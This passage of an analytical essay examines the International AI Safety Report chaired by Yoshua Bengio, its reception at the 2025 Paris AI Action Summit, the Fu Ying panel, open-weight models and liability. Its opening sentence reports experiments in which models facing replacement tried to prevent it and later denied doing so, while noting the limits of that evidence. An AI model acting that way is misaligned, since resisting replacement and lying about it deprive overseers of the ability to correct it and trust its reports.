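He then discussed loss of control and cited experiments in which models that read they were about to be replaced tried to prevent it and later denied having done so. These experiments show that a model can behave this way in a situation researchers set up, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use or whether it has anything like a wish to survive.

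According to Van de Blankevoort, Bengio wanted companies to research all the areas of risk that the report identifies. He thought they were investing too little because competition made them concentrate on capabilities, and because they lacked an incentive such as liability or the threat of legal action. This fills the gap in the argument he had made to the Guardian. A company with a narrow lead skimps on testing when a careless release costs it little. If the law makes every developer pay for the harm it causes, they all have more reason to test carefully, and no company has to slow down alone.

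In the panel discussion that followed, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, argued instead that companies already have a commercial reason to behave well, because they need their customers' trust. "Good governance is good business," she said. Her argument is convincing for faults that customers notice, such as a chatbot that gives wrong answers or leaks private data, but less so for the risks that worried Bengio most. The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have been customers of the company whose model the attacker used.

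Liability also has a weakness in such cases, because a court can award damages only after the harm, and the damages for a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns. A developer that expects a lesser disaster to bankrupt it anyway has little reason to guard against the very worst outcomes, so liability would work better for medium-sized harms than for the extinction Bengio had spoken of five days earlier.

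The report provides part of the case for legal incentives. One of its key findings is that developers can use, and regulators can require, techniques for assessing and reducing risks, though all of these techniques have limitations. The report does not address whether regulators should require them. Bengio answered that question in his own name.

### Whether an outspoken chair compromises the report

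Bengio chose the report's writers and had final say over its text, and in the same fortnight he was calling for regulation and warning of extinction. A sceptical reader could reasonably suspect that his opinions had influenced the report. The staff list in the French summary adds to the suspicion because the scientific lead, Sören Mindermann, and two of the ten members of the secretariat came from Mila, Bengio's institute.

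The full edition repeats the interim report's disclaimer that the text does not represent the chair's views. This is a poor defence, because two sentences later the same disclaimer states that the chair has ultimate responsibility for the report and oversaw it from beginning to end. A disclaimer also can't show what influenced the people who wrote the report.

The choice of contributors is better evidence. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University was one of the writers, and his colleague Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, argued that AI would transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that drastic policies based on fear of superintelligence could make matters worse. Both men therefore had good reason to protest if the report presented Bengio's fears as settled science.

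Their names on the list don't prove that they agreed with every sentence, though. The rules let members of the Expert Advisory Panel have their objections printed, and neither man was on the panel. The senior advisers also included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who share many of Bengio's fears.

The report's text is the strongest evidence that Bengio did not use his final say to promote his own opinions. They would most likely have appeared in the discussion of loss of control, but the writers included the views of people who doubt the whole scenario. The report either treats each major point he made in public more cautiously than he did or does not address it. A chair can also influence which studies the writers include and how much space they give to each risk, and comparing the report with his speeches would not reveal that. Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish panel member, had complained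 about the negative tone of the interim edition. But the governments already knew Bengio's views, since he had signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

The objection is stronger when applied to how the public understood the report. AFP placed the remark about humanity disappearing directly before a sentence about the 100 or so experts who had contributed, and a hurried reader could easily take the remark as their joint finding. Hemmadi, who covered the launch without interviewing Bengio, wrote that the report made no specific recommendations and that experts disagreed about the technology's downsides.

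Bengio could have reduced the confusion and still shared his opinions. Gaël Varoquaux, a French computer scientist and one of the report's senior advisers, gave a talk that January on the report and his own criticism of the belief that bigger AI models are better. At the start of his slides, *AI* (Varoquaux, 2025), he told the audience to expect the "main messages of collaborative reports" plus "personal views". Bengio made a similar distinction on 11 February, when he explained that the report made no recommendations and then made his own. This helps the audience, but journalists may still quote the opinion without the explanation.

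## How Fu Ying, the summit and its critics received the report

While in Paris, Bengio also discussed the report with Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister and ambassador to the UK who is now an academic at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They shared a panel with Alondra Nelson, who had advised the Biden administration on AI. The Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's policy organisation, hosted the discussion as one of the summit's many side events. (Zhao, in *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, dates the panel to Monday 10 February, the day the summit opened. OpenUK's *AI Action Summit / Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA AI Openness Report* (2025) gives the day before.)

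### Two accounts of the panel

The BBC, in *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, reported "heated exchanges". Fu thanked Bengio for the "very, very long" report, said the Chinese translation ran to about 400 pages, and admitted she hadn't finished it. The BBC also took her explanation of why China called its own body a network as a dig at the AI Safety Institute. She said there were already lots of institutes and that the name emphasised collaboration.

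Fu's own version, in Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), is much friendlier. There, she makes the remark about the network in answer to a question about why China had no AI safety institute, and she leaves out the joke about length. She says that the report received much attention in China, and that she found one sentence "particularly thought provoking", the conclusion that "the decisions of societies and governments on how to navigate this uncertainty" will determine which path we take.

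The two accounts are compatible, since someone can joke about a report's length and still take it seriously. The only real disagreement in the BBC's story is about open models. The joke even supports Fu's claim that people in China were paying attention. The UK government published only the executive summary in Chinese, so someone else had apparently translated the rest.

Her choice of sentence is more revealing than the joke. The writers could not recommend policies, and that sentence leaves the decision to governments, so a former diplomat can praise it without committing China to anything. If they had recommended that governments license advanced models, for example, she would have had to agree or object. The ban on recommendations also made it easy for any government to welcome the report and then set it aside.

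Fu told the panel that AI was advancing quickly while relations between China and the United States, which both countries needed to manage its risks, were getting worse. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) recalled telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that if countries used advanced AI against each other, the machines were "more likely to gain the upper hand". Her warning resembles Bengio's argument about the race, and she conceded that Chinese developers moved fast and that "risky stuff occurs" at such a pace. But she blamed the lack of cooperation on American efforts to block Chinese technology. Bengio's argument, however, applies to any company with a narrow lead, including a Chinese company whose closest rival is also Chinese.

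### Whether openness makes AI safer

Fu argued that open-source AI gives people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems", and that "the lack of transparency among the giants makes people nervous". Bengio objected that criminals could misuse open models, but conceded that it was easier to find faults in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT.

"Open source" is a loose term here. Anyone can read the code of ordinary open-source software. DeepSeek released R1's trained parameters and a detailed technical report but no training code, and OpenUK describes how engineers at the AI company Hugging Face began reconstructing what was missing. Outsiders could run, alter and test R1 for as long as they liked, but they couldn't work out how it functioned by reading it, as they could with a program's code.

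Openness makes problems easier to detect, as Bengio accepted, but solving them is harder. If a researcher finds a prompt that makes an open-weight model write working malware, the developer can publish a corrected version. A hospital or bank will probably install it, but a criminal will keep the old one. The developer of a closed model can change it for everyone at once. Openness therefore helps most with malfunctions, which users want fixed, and least with malicious use, because malicious users have no reason to install the fix. Fu seems to have had malfunctions in mind, and Bengio malicious use.

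The report's findings lend support to both of them, but a company can give outsiders better access to a model without publishing its parameters. Letting independent testers examine a closed model thoroughly would partly address Fu's complaint about the giants without giving criminals a copy.

OpenUK, a British body that promotes open technology, was closer to Fu's position. It called the report "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that preferred "tools not rules". OpenUK's chief example was ROOST, a new venture with about $30 million to build free online safety software. *Reflections on the 2025 AI Action Summit*, by OpenMined, which exhibited there, says ROOST would help combat terrorist and violent extremist content. Such software is useful, but it wouldn't stop someone from using a downloaded model to plan a cyberattack.

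OpenUK also found the report long and dense but disputed none of its findings. Ciarán Seoighe had raised more substantial objections to the tone and omissions of the interim edition.

### The report's place at the summit

Bello (2025) wrote the guide *Context and Agenda for the 2025 AI Action Summit* for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Bello expected the report to be presented in Paris. The UK government says it "was presented" at the summit. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the AI forecaster Wildeford (2025) wrote that the organisers had pushed it into a side event and "ignored it completely". Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, both place the report in "a back room".

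The disagreement is partly about what counts as the summit. The French organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* gives its dates as 6 to 11 February, which includes the scientific conference at the École Polytechnique where Bengio discussed the report. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) uses the name only for the meetings of 10 and 11 February at the Grand Palais in Paris, and calls the longer period "AI Action Week".

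The British claim is correct on the wider definition but doubtful on the narrower one. Bengio spoke in the main programme on the morning of 10 February, alongside Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Sana Zakaria of the research institute RAND Europe. But OpenMined recalls the session as a discussion of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, not a presentation of the report. The next day he presented the report at the side event with Microsoft, in a ten-minute slot, according to the programme in Renaissance Numérique's *AI Evaluation and Learning from High Stakes Industries and Technologies*.

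"Ignored it completely" is therefore too strong, at least for how people treated Bengio. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls him "omnipresent at the side events". But none of these accounts mentions anyone presenting the findings to the assembled heads of government.

The French organisers alluded to the report in their press kit but did not name it. They credited Bletchley with starting work on "a solid scientific consensus", and wrote that the time had come for technical solutions and common standards. They seem to have regarded the scientific work as finished, but the International AI Safety Report had not found the science so settled, least of all on loss of control.

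Critics also accused Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy for the summit, of dismissing existential risk as science fiction in her opening remarks. Xinhua's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025) quotes her as saying it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world" of applying AI. She had used the same contrast in the press kit when she wrote about demystifying AI for the public. The quoted remark is milder than the critics' version of it, though they may have judged the mood correctly.

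### What the governments signed

The signatories of the summit's declaration did not mention the report. In the text on the Canadian prime minister's website, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments that began there. They did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

The summit declaration covers jobs, energy use, market concentration, intellectual property and the reliability of information. The International AI Safety Report discusses all of these too, so the declaration overlaps with much of the report, though it does not draw on it. The signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to a scientific panel on AI, meaning the new United Nations panel rather than Bengio's.

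The timing left Bengio little chance to influence the summit declaration. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that the EU's member states began approving it on 5 February, a week after he published the report. They finished on the evening of 6 February, four days before the leaders' meetings began at the Grand Palais. According to Transformer, which had leaked a draft before the summit, the final version was identical to that draft. A week is short for a 298-page report, but governments had had the interim edition since May, so lack of time doesn't explain why the declaration omits the gravest risks.

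Fifty-eight countries signed, including China, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom did not. Wildeford adds that Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines signed at Bletchley but not in Paris.

The British government, which had commissioned the report, explained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The US gave no official reason, but CSIS reports that the Americans disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a story in the Times that the US had demanded that the text leave out existential risk, the environment and the United Nations. The declaration refers to the environment and the United Nations but not to existential risk.

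### What people thought the summit had missed

Bengio wrote on X that science shows AI poses major risks on a timescale that "requires world leaders to take them much more seriously", and that the summit "missed this opportunity". Axios quoted him in *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*.

Bengio's claim about timescale goes further than his report, in which experts disagreed widely about the timing. The evidence supports the weaker claim that nobody can rule out serious harm soon. That may well be reason enough for leaders to pay more attention, but Bengio presented his claim as a scientific finding when it was partly his own judgement about how much caution to take.

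Amodei made a different complaint in almost the same words, calling the summit a "missed opportunity", Davies reports in *'Devoid of any meaning'*. He wanted the next one to focus on the risks of AI, the coming economic upheaval and "the need for democracies to keep the lead". Amodei runs one of the companies competing for the lead, and Bengio had spent the fortnight arguing that this competition makes developers careless.

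Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called the declaration a step backwards and said its weakness had led countries not to sign. His account fits Britain's explanation for not signing but not the reported American one. Stuart Russell, one of the report's senior advisers, had already called the leaked draft's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

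These critics mostly wanted the next summit, in India, to return to safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was just as disappointed, thought that would be a mistake. He argued in his commentary for RUSI that a meeting that tried to cover growth, inclusion and extreme risk together would do none of them well. He preferred separate talks about the most advanced models, partly because the US might accept narrow rules that didn't apply to the rest of the economy.

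Müller and Spielkamp run AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of AI. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, they complained about the enthusiasm for ever larger models, which consume huge amounts of energy and water, rely on people in precarious jobs and enrich a handful of companies. They were glad that sustainability was on the agenda, but they dismissed the summit's new Coalition for Sustainable AI as window dressing because its members had accepted no enforceable obligations.

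Müller and Spielkamp doubt that massive general-purpose models are the right kind of AI to build. Their objection could also apply to the report, whose writers asked how to make general-purpose AI safer. Bengio's own preference for tightly constrained tools is closer to their position than his report is, although he came to it out of fear of losing control rather than concern about energy or corporate power.

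Davies also spoke to David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, who thought the declaration neglected existing harms and wanted more discussion of poorer countries' access to computing power. Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique, the think tank behind Bengio's talk on 11 February, said that on fundamental rights the signatories had "just committed to talking more".

### The case for a different summit

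The French organisers justified changing the subject by arguing in their press kit that a few private companies were gaining control of a technology that could help discover treatments and improve education. They also said that only seven countries took part in the main international AI initiatives, while 119 took part in none. About 100 people from 30 countries had attended the Bletchley summit, while more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris. Macron's office said it didn't want "just a conversation between the US and China", according to Maddyness' *Everything you need to know about the AI Action Summit* (2025). The most concrete result was Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI with an initial $400 million.

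This is a serious argument. A government whose citizens can barely get access to AI has little reason to spend a whole summit on the dangers of models that other countries build, and Bengio's report did not cover the benefits at all. But the argument only supports adding subjects. It doesn't explain why the organisers made so little room for safety, especially as they had called safety and security "central to trust" in their own press kit. Macron's wish to attract investors probably had something to do with it. He announced €109 billion of investment in French AI on the first day, and a long session on catastrophic risk would have been awkward alongside that announcement.

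In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) welcomed the summit's turn away from AI safety.

JD Vance, the US vice president, told the leaders, "I am not here to talk about AI safety." He argued that hasty laws could kill the industry, and that the EU's data protection rules already made selling in Europe so complicated that some small companies were discouraged from trying. Wildeford agreed that excessive regulation is a problem, but thought Vance was wrong to treat safety concerns as mainly a scheme to benefit the biggest technology companies, since those companies generally lobby against regulation.

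Vance's point about small companies is a strong argument against rules for everyone who makes or sells AI, but a weaker one against rules for only the most advanced models, because few small companies can afford to train those. He also described the risk of acting too early but not the risk of waiting, which is the other half of the report's evidence dilemma.

### Support for later editions

The project continued despite the lack of attention in Paris. The British government kept the secretariat and later moved the report from its own publications page to a separate website. OpenUK had described the report as a British document, and the move probably helped it look less like one.

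Bengio was still chair when his team issued its second Key Update in November 2025. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* also lists a new title for him, scientific director of LawZero, the non-profit he founded to develop his "Scientist AI". By then he was promoting his own safety method while chairing a neutral survey of such methods.

American support was less secure. The US had joined the Expert Advisory Panel under President Biden, who left office nine days before the report came out, and Vance's speech gave Bengio little reason to count on the new administration's support.

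The report got a better hearing at the summit in India in February 2026. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* summarises a session there with Bengio, Alondra Nelson, Singapore's minister for digital development Josephine Teo and the head of the UK's institute. Teo suggested that governments set mandatory safety standards for AI, much as furniture makers must show that their products are durable. Bengio recommended assessing the risk of each capability separately, since models can be good at one task and poor at another, and warned that careless scientific claims could mislead policymakers.
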